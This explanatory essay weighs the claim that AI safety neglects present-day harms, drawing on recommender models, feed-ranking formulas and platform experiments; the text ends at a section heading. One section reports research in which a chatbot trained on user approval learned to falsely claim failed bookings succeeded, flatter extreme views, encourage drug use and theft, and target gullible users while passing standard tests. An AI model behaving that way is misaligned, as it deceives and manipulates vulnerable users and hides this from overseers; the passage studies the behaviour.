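# Present-day harms of digital technology and the claim that AI safety neglects them

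## The dispute and its terms

Digital technology already harms some people, including some who never chose to use it. Companies tune feeds to hold attention, game makers steer players into purchases, police arrest people after facial recognition misidentifies them, and public agencies use software to pick out suspected fraudsters. AI safety, a research and policy community, works mainly on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals nobody meant to give them), serious misuse such as help with building biological weapons, and people losing control of highly capable systems. Its critics say it gives too little attention to harms that already exist and too much to risks that have not materialised. Many of these critics belong to AI ethics, a related community that mainly studies discrimination, privacy, accountability and other effects of deployed AI systems on people.

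### The two communities

According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, work on aligning AI with human values grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the worry in 2003 with a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Most academics thought the subject fringe until recently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave it a technical agenda of five problems, which Roytburg and Miller summarise in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They include reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the intended task, and the difficulty of supervising work that takes a lot of time or money to check. Much of the field's money came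 from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions brought the people involved into one community.

AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note. Its researchers put out much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, some of it on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Speed is one reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, an age in this field. The safety papers that do go through peer review appear mostly at the big general conferences on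 machine learning and language processing, according to Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*

AI ethics has roots in applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science, and in early studies that found discrimination in working systems for face analysis, health care and web search. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning ran for more than four years before its organisers expanded it into a conference, FAT* (2018), at New York University, where they expected over 450 people. That conference, now called FAccT, and AIES, which began the same year, are the field's two main venues. Ethics researchers also publish widely at general AI conferences.

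The two groups can look at the same failure very differently. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describe a health system's software that was supposed to allocate care by need but used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for need. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, the software underestimated how much care those patients needed. A safety researcher will recognise a badly specified objective, the kind of error that could become catastrophic in a more powerful system. An ethics researcher will want to know why the spending was unequal, who approved the software and what redress the patients have.

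Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the term "AI safety" should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They concede that people in the field often use it more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The claim that AI safety neglects present-day harms depends on the narrow meaning. Under the broad meaning, a study of biased hiring software is AI safety work, and the dispute is about how much of the field's work should address each kind of harm.

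### What counts as a present-day harm

A present-day harm is damage to people or society from technology already in use. Four cases give an idea of the range.

- Manipulation: in 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of using confusing button layouts that led players into purchases they did not want.
- Surveillance: in January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to security footage.
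- Social media effects: in 2022 a London coroner found that online content about self-harm and suicide had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, who was 14. Algorithms had selected some of it for her unasked.
- Automated decisions: the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud on the basis of AI-made risk profiles and demanded large repayments, which pushed them into poverty, as Brauner and Chan recount.

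Software contributed to these harms to very different degrees. A confusing button involves little or no AI. In Detroit, officers chose to treat a computer's suggestion as grounds for arrest, and in the Netherlands, officials chose to demand the money. The claim that digital technology harms people is therefore broader than the claim that AI does, and a critic who holds AI safety responsible for addressing all of these harms has to explain why a community formed around AI should also work on button layouts.

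"Present-day" is also less likely to mislead than the more common "near-term". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that discrimination and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while problems with controlling AI may cause serious damage within a decade, if they have not already.

### How the quarrel became public

Researchers had argued for years, mostly among themselves, about whether AI safety neglects present-day harms when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories, who numbered more than 2,000 within days and later more than 30,000, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They warned of losing control of civilisation, but also of propaganda and lost jobs, and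 they wanted outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

The first reference in the letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, one of its authors, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that being able to ignore "active harms right now" was a privilege not everyone had. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors (2023) published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned them out. They said the letter left out the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few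 hands. They blamed the omission on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future.

Their charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms goes too far, because the letter discussed propaganda and liability. They are right that it did not address exploited workers or stolen data. It also did not mention discrimination, the central subject of AI ethics.

The Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk* two months later, on 30 May. It was a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it at its release, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The sentence contains nothing about harms already under way, but in the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023),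 the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of grappling with misinformation and malicious use at the same time as extinction risk.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues later made the fullest case that talk of extinction distracts, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year and people have only so much attention, so a new top priority must take legislation and attention away from mass surveillance, manipulation and other harms. Brauner and Chan, who had helped to collect signatures, replied in August that distraction was the objection they heard most, and that present and future harms share causes such as competitive pressure and weak accountability.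 In October the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice issued a joint open letter on both present harms and emerging threats.

Bristow and colleagues warn against sorting everyone in this dispute into two camps, since people within each camp disagree and many people fit neither. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, signed the extinction statement and later co-wrote *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which argues for joint work on problems the two communities share.

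### Four claims in one complaint

The statement "AI safety neglects present-day harms" contains at least four claims, and evidence that would settle one can be useless for another.

1. The harms are real and large. Testing this takes experiments, population studies, audits, and records of what happened to particular people.
2. AI safety does little about them. The evidence is what the community publishes and funds, and what its members get written into company policy and law.
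3. Concern about long-term risk takes attention or money away from them. For this, someone has to estimate how much attention the harms would have received otherwise.
4. AI safety ought to do more about them. Facts bear on this, such as how likely the future risks are and what one more researcher could achieve on either side. So do values, such as how much weight to give people who are badly off today.

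People often go from saying that present-day harms are large and that AI safety does little about them to saying that AI safety is at fault. But a heart charity does little about malaria, which kills a great many people, and hardly anyone blames the charity. A critic also needs a reason why the AI safety community in particular should act, perhaps that it has relevant skills, or that it claims to speak for humanity's safety and governments listen to it. The neglect claim, that AI safety gives present-day harms less effort than they deserve, therefore rests on both the low effort and the judgement that it should be higher.

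The distraction claim is only about displacement. It could be false while the neglect claim is true, if funding and public concern grew for both sets of problems but safety researchers still ignored one of them. Richards and colleagues support the distraction claim with the premise that attention is finite. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish where the attention now going to extinction risk would otherwise have gone. Reading about extinction might displace reading about facial recognition, reading about celebrities, or very little at all.

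### What each kind of evidence can show

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets a treatment. Researchers might pay a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers to leave a social media platform for a month. With enough people, the two halves start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so if their moods later differ by more than chance would explain, leaving the platform caused the difference. That makes experiments the best tool for studying cause and effect. But most are short, and volunteers may not resemble everyone else. Having one person quit while all their friends stay also doesn't show what life would be like without the platform. Experiments are also expensive, and Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) note in *Studying People to Study AI* that trials of how AI design affects people remain rare for that reason.

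In a natural experiment, events partly replace random assignment. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so researchers can compare students who already had it with those who did not. Such experiments can capture effects on a whole community over a longer time. The comparison depends on the assumption that the colleges would otherwise have followed similar trends, which researchers can test but never fully prove. Researchers can also study only the events that happened, and Facebook in 2004 had no algorithmic feed.

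A long-term tracking study asks the same people the same questions over several years, so it can show whether heavy use came before or after low mood. By comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones, researchers can also rule out the influence of traits that stay fixed. They cannot rule out other things that change during the study, such as a divorce in the family that leaves a teenager both unhappier and more often online. People also estimate their own screen time poorly.

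Researchers audit a system by examining what it does, for instance by feeding it matched cases or comparing its errors across groups. Auditors can show that software scores Black patients as needing less care than equally sick white patients. To learn what happened to those patients, auditors have to look beyond the system, and they often depend on its owner for access.

Court records contain evidence that researchers rarely get, such as internal emails and testimony under oath. They can establish what a company knew and when, or how one person came to harm, but not how often such harm occurs. Lawyers choose documents to win their case, and many cases settle without any finding of fault. An inquest into one girl's death doesn't establish how many others saw the same posts and came to no harm.

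Paper counts depend heavily on definitions, even though counting looks like the most objective method here. Silva and Oduro had a language model sort conference papers into safety, ethics and other classes by title and abstract. Their rules put most work on social bias in language models under ethics, so, as they admit, the finding that race research is ethics research is "partly true by construction". They added measures that do not rely on the labels, such as whether a safety abstract mentions harm to people. Still, a count of conference papers leaves out the blog posts and preprints where much safety research appears, and it does not cover money, lobbying or whether a paper helped anybody.

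### How big is 0.1 SD?

Studies of wellbeing use many different questionnaires, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If wellbeing scores average 50 with an SD of 10, an effect of 0.1 SD is one point. A gain of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th percentile of the original scores.

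A worsening of symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations is hard to notice in one person but can matter across a population. If 10% of people have symptoms severe enough for a diagnosis and everyone's symptoms worsen by that amount, the share rises to nearly 12%, or almost 19,000 extra people in every million.

An average effect of 0.1 SD can also mean that everyone gets worse by 0.1 SD, or that one person in ten gets worse by a full SD while the other nine are unaffected. These situations would call for different remedies. An estimate of 0.1 SD with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.25 is also compatible with no effect. And 0.1 SD from a month off a platform is a different quantity from 0.1 SD per extra hour of daily use, even though the two look identical in a headline.

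## How maximising engagement can harm users: models and simulations

Platforms measure engagement, the user activity that software can record (clicks, likes, replies, time spent), and order posts to increase it. This is the suspected cause of many complaints about social media. Models can show which assumptions would lead to harm, but not how often harm occurs. Researchers can then check whether those assumptions hold on real platforms.

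### How a feed ranks posts

An algorithmic feed is a stream of posts that software chooses and orders for each user. Most major platforms build theirs on the same template, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* (2023). For each candidate post, the software predicts the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability p by a weight w that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

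score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

X, formerly Twitter, published a new version of its ranking code in August 2026. Social Media Today listed some of the weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, about 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post. The following example uses invented probabilities for two posts from accounts a user follows. A holiday photo has a 0.10 chance of a like, a 0.01 chance of a reply and a 0.001 chance that the user copies its link, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. A provocative political post has a 0.04 chance of a like, a 0.04 chance of a reply and a 0.0002 chance of a report, so it scores 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.047, or about 0.17. The political post ranks above the photo, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

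The weights apply to the predicted probability of each reaction, not to a running count of reactions. After the release, many people wrongly repeated that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), a mistake that JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a huge weight to affect the order of posts. JOPR counted about sixty predictions for each post and several adjustments made after the weighted predictions are added up. For instance, X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 so that one prolific account doesn't fill the feed.

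Companies often change these weights. According to one reading reproduced in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), Twitter weighted a reply as heavily as 27 reposts in 2023. In August 2026, a reply counted as much as five reposts. Narayanan was glad in 2023 that Twitter seemed to ignore how long people paused on a post, because ranking by pauses promotes posts people can't help staring at. The 2026 code, however, includes predicted viewing time, at a tiny weight of 0.004 per second.

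### Clicks against benefit

The formula has no term for whether the user is better off. Suppose people click item A 30% of the time and each click leaves them 1 unit worse off, perhaps because A is a quarrel they'll regret joining. They click item B only 10% of the time, but each click leaves them 2 units better off. A feed that ranks by clicks would show A. Over 100 showings, A would get 30 clicks and leave users 30 units worse off, while B would get 10 clicks and leave them 20 units better off.

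The example assumes that people click on things that are bad for them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this could happen even on a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the bowl would disappear, although refilling it would have been right if it had held salad.

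In their model each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view counts as what the user really wants. Four quantities matter. The average item is worth v to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item the reflective self still wants more with probability q. And with probability p, which they call moreishness, an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one whatever the reflective self would prefer. Once the reflective self has had enough, every further item costs W and gives nothing back. The averages for one visit are:

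items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected net benefit is negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform altogether. Here is what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
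| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Engagement doubles and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. If the platform had instead improved its content, so that q rose to 0.9 while p stayed at 0, users would again view 10 items per visit, but with a net benefit of 10. The company could not tell the two changes apart from the length of visits alone.

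In the model, a moderate level of moreishness can be best for the user if more moreish items are also more valuable, but the level that maximises engagement still leaves the user with no net benefit.

The result has a limit that matters as much for the neglect claim as the result itself. At worst the user gains nothing, because a user who expected to lose would not visit. Getting the losses in the example of A and B requires a plausible assumption that the model lacks, such as that people misjudge how much a visit will harm them or go because all their friends are there. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out how past use of an addictive product changes later cravings.

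Real feeds seem to depart from what users say they care about. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) picked the values their feed should favour, the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. Stated values are a better guide than clicks to what users prefer on reflection, but they don't measure benefit, since someone who sincerely values serious news may still be right to skip it on a bad evening.

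### Feeds that change the user

So far the user's tastes have stayed fixed. Suppose instead that a user clicks item A with probability 0.30 at first, but with probability 0.40 after seeing it once, while item C always gets a click with probability 0.32. The system has two slots to fill, one after the other. A system that looks one step ahead shows C first because it is more likely to get a click, then shows C again for the same reason, for a total of 0.64 expected clicks. A system that plans both steps shows A twice and expects 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 clicks. It gives up 0.02 expected clicks in the first slot to gain 0.08 in the second, and that gain comes entirely from changing the user's tastes.

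Whether the change is bad depends on what A is. The arithmetic is the same whether A is a chess lesson, which would give the user a hobby, or a conspiracy theory, which would be worse. Looking only one step ahead doesn't prevent such changes. If A had started at 0.33, the one-step system would have shown it and changed the user by accident.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has used social media as an existing example of misaligned optimisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) summarise the worry in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. A recommender trained this way might choose posts partly for their long-term influence on the user, and so alter the user's interests and beliefs. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the designers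 reward the system for clicks and making users more pliable is one way to get them.

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The users drifted towards tastes that the feed would satisfy more easily, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. A recommender trained to plan ahead earned an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for one that looked a single step ahead. The researchers then scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had started with. The one-step system's score fell to 1.99 and the planner's to −0.08, which means the planner's users were enjoying things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start.

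People's tastes also change on their own, so Carroll and colleagues needed a baseline for natural change. They used the tastes that users developed when a recommender picked items at random. Adding a penalty for departing from the original and natural tastes cut the planner's engagement to 5.28 but raised its score when judged by users' original tastes to 6.21. They say that they designed the simulation so that a planner could gain from manipulation, and that this may not be true of real settings.

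Kasirzadeh and Evans defined the problem more precisely. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations never affected later preferences. The planner in the example of A and C is tampering by this definition, because it would have shown C if A had been fixed at 0.30.

They then trained a recommender to show simulated users 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. The researchers also assumed, based loosely on studies of polarisation, that articles from the opposing side made users keener on articles from their own. The trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify left-wing users. It then showed them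 mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, followed by left-wing ones, which they had become more likely to click. It did something similar to every type of user except the centrist.

The researchers built the backlash into the simulation, so the results are evidence about the learning method, not about voters. They also used a small-scale method that provably converges on the best strategy. The larger systems that companies use have no such guarantee, so an industrial recommender might never find the same strategy.

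### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot has many more ways to earn a click or a thumbs-up than a feed does, because it writes its own posts while a feed can only choose among existing ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a small language model that already had safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users.

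Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme, and encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. These cases resemble item A, where the approval is immediate and the harm comes later or out of sight. In a fourth setting, which is closer to the planner, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it.

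Williams and colleagues next made most of the simulated users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints in their background descriptions that they were gullible or overdependent, and it treated everyone else properly. A company checking average behaviour could easily miss this. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training helped little. Filtering out bad conversations with another model helped somewhat more, but sometimes the chatbot manipulated users more subtly instead.

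Chatbots are not normally given a note saying that a real user is gullible, and Williams and colleagues call the smoking scenario unrealistic. Their assumption about ratings has better support. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Do real platforms plan ahead?

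The public evidence on X mostly suggests that its system predicts a user's next reaction. JOPR's walkthrough of the August 2026 code describes estimates of what a user will do with each post, and nothing that plans a sequence of posts to change that user. But this is one blogger's AI-assisted reading of one company's code. Other companies have at least tried planning. Carroll and colleagues cite reinforcement learning work led by YouTube and Meta that brought significant gains in real use, and Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook had begun to build such systems into its platform. Designers control how far ahead these systems look by choosing a discount factor, which sets how much a future click counts compared with one now. When the discount factor is near zero, the system behaves like one that considers only the next reaction.

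A company can also select for changes in its users even if none of its software plans ahead. Suppose it runs two rankers for six months each, both of which optimise only for the user's immediate response, and keeps the one with the higher usage at the end. If one of them happens to make users easier to please, the company will keep that one. Inspecting the code that orders today's feed therefore can't rule out the problem.

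Optimising over a longer horizon can also have benefits. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to come back, so a company that prioritised return visits over long ones would serve people better. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, however, a longer horizon is what rewards the system for changing users. Which effect is larger on a real platform is an empirical question that simulations cannot settle.

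Harm of the first kind, where clicks and benefit diverge, requires no planning. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that predicting replies had contributed most to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. The formula counted angry replies like any others. X responded by raising the weight on replies between people who follow each other. Bier said this had cut ragebait enormously and Engadget's reporter disagreed, based on their own feed, but neither offered a measurement. X has continued to make adjustments. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the December release, describes labels that would stop predicted replies from counting for posts written to attract them, but Mick could not confirm that X had switched this on.

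### Telling a changed taste from a discovered one

If someone's feed fills up with politics over a year and they click on more and more of it, the feed may have made them more political, or it may have gradually detected an interest they already had. The record of clicks looks much the same in both cases. Reading the platform's code doesn't settle the question either, because the predictions come from trained models and personal data that platforms keep private. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

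An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would randomly assign some users to see more of A for a few months and others to see less, then show both groups the same posts, chosen without regard to anyone's history. The group that had seen more of A would click on it more often than the other group if the feed had created the taste, and equally often if the feed had only discovered it. A second test some weeks later would show whether any difference lasted.

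With about 350 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a jump from 30% to 40%, as in the worked example. Detecting a rise of one percentage point as reliably would take about 33,000 people in each group. A platform could quickly arrange an experiment of that size, but a university would find it very difficult.

Even a clear difference would not establish harm, or tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. To test for tampering, researchers would need the company's models and data so that they could retrain the recommender as if users never changed and see whether its choices differed. They could establish harm only by asking the users whether they were glad of the change, or by finding out how it had affected their lives.

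## Experiments that change the feed

Several research teams have changed what people see on Facebook, Instagram and X and then measured the effects. Most studied politics, and many measured affective polarisation, meaning dislike of people who support the other party. The usual tool is a "feeling thermometer", on which participants rate a party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

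### What the ranking shows and what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking without changing it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets in the engagement ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked each user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

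Tweets picked by the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (by 0.24 SD each). Users felt worse about the other side after reading them (by 0.17 SD). These figures describe reactions to single tweets, so they aren't comparable with the effects on lasting attitudes reported below.

Overall, users liked the tweets the ranking chose very slightly more than the newest tweets (0.06 SD), but they liked the political tweets it chose less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent longer on the platform with the engagement ranking. There is therefore a gap between what holds people's attention and what they say they want for political tweets, but this audit gives little sign of one for other tweets.

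Milli and colleagues also rebuilt each user's feed from the tweets the user had said they wanted. The new feeds contained less anger and hostility. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and perhaps few of those were civil posts by opponents. Still, a feed that follows users' stated wishes could be both more pleasant and more one-sided.

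### Switching Facebook's algorithm off

An audit can't show whether a feed has lasting effects on people. The largest attempt to find out took place around the 2020 US election, when more than 25 academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They used invitations in people's feeds to recruit nearly 200,000 volunteers for a set of experiments. In the best known of these, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of users on each platform a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the others with the usual algorithm (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023).

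The chronological group spent much less time on both platforms. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of content from untrustworthy sources in their Facebook feeds rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

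Other experiments in the project had similar results. Researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 Facebook users, and in another trial they removed all reshared posts. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a trial that removed political ads for six weeks before the election, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, although people who saw no reshares ended up knowing less about the news.

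There are several possible reasons. The chronological feed showed people less abuse but more dubious news, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Participants' friends still used the algorithmic feed and could pass on what it had shown them. Neil Malhotra, one of the lead researchers, suggested in Savchuk (2023), *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, that political attitudes are "very sticky", and that people who get bored with Facebook may watch cable TV instead.

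Meta paid for the research and handled the individual data, but it did not pay the academics and could not veto their findings. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) made a more specific criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, many of them designed to hold back false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group used an altered algorithm for part of the study. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In a separate set of Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy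 outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election, when the emergency changes could have affected the feed. Much of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed may therefore have been temporary.

The public knows little about most of the 63 changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One pushed posts with keywords about voter fraud lower in the feed until Meta ended it on 30 November. Others did the same to probable hate speech until early December. So the comparison feed seems to have changed at least twice in three months.

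Guess and colleagues replied that they stood by their methods and results and had warned against Meta's simpler reading of them. Their paper had also said that a different ranking system might have produced different results. According to Courthouse News, Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

The criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects users from misinformation. It gives no reason to think that people's attitudes changed, but it does limit how widely the finding applies, because part of the comparison was with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. Malhotra himself says that the results apply only to autumn 2020.

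### Switching X's algorithm on

Guess and colleagues took people off an algorithm they had been using, often for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also studied what happens when people start using one. They didn't need X's help, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one.

The polling company YouGov recruited active US users of X in July 2023 and paid them a few dollars to use a randomly assigned feed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Before the study, 1,206 of them had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, which is X's default. About half of each group were randomly assigned to the other feed, so the study contained two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off.

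Among people who began on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed scored 0.12 SD higher on a combined index of conservative attitudes (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). They gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime (0.11 SD), objected more to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump (0.08 SD) and were more sympathetic to the Kremlin's side in the war in Ukraine (0.12 SD). They also used X more. Partisanship, affective polarisation and wellbeing did not detectably change.

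Among those who began on the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. This group was three times as large as the other, so the sample was large enough to detect an effect. The published figures imply that the true effect on the combined index was probably between −0.03 and 0.06 SD, a range that excludes a reversal of 0.12 SD.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the figure was 89% among those who let the researchers check with a browser extension. Gauthier and colleagues compared everyone by assigned feed, whether or not they had used it, which tends to make an effect look slightly smaller. Their estimates for people who complied were very similar.

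When the researchers split the sample by party, the conservative shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly shifted, but the groups were too small for a reliable test.

People of any party might worry that a company's ranking can change opinions about a war or a criminal case as a side effect of keeping users busy. A move to the right is no more harmful in itself than a move to the left. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11% and 27%. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in that setting happened to be conservative. In another setting, it might push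 opinion to the left.

### Why switching off is not the reverse of switching on

The raw answers from Gauthier and colleagues' four groups make the asymmetry easier to see:

| Feed before the study | Assigned feed | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% |
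| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Only the people who began and stayed on the chronological feed clearly differed from the rest. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed roughly matched its established users, but established users who had switched to the chronological feed had not shifted back.

Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is that people follow accounts they discover through the algorithm and keep following them after it is turned off. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference was clearest for conservative activists. The researchers also found that if the people who were moved returned to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage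 points higher than for people who had never switched.

Someone who has used the algorithm for years probably made those discoveries long ago, which would explain why switching it off has no effect. Meta's null result is consistent with this explanation, since Guess and colleagues tested only the switch from the algorithm to a chronological feed. In the comparison that both studies made, neither found that switching off the algorithm changed political attitudes or affective polarisation.

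The explanation is plausible but not established. The researchers had data on followed accounts for only 2,387 participants, of whom 556 had begun on the chronological feed. People who had chosen that feed were also older, better educated and more interested in news. The results held after adjusting for those differences, but the adjustment could not account for an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, that might make people both avoid the algorithm and react to it more strongly. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking a random group of established users to unfollow the accounts the algorithm had introduced to them, and seeing whether their opinions moved back.

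### Moving hostile posts up and down

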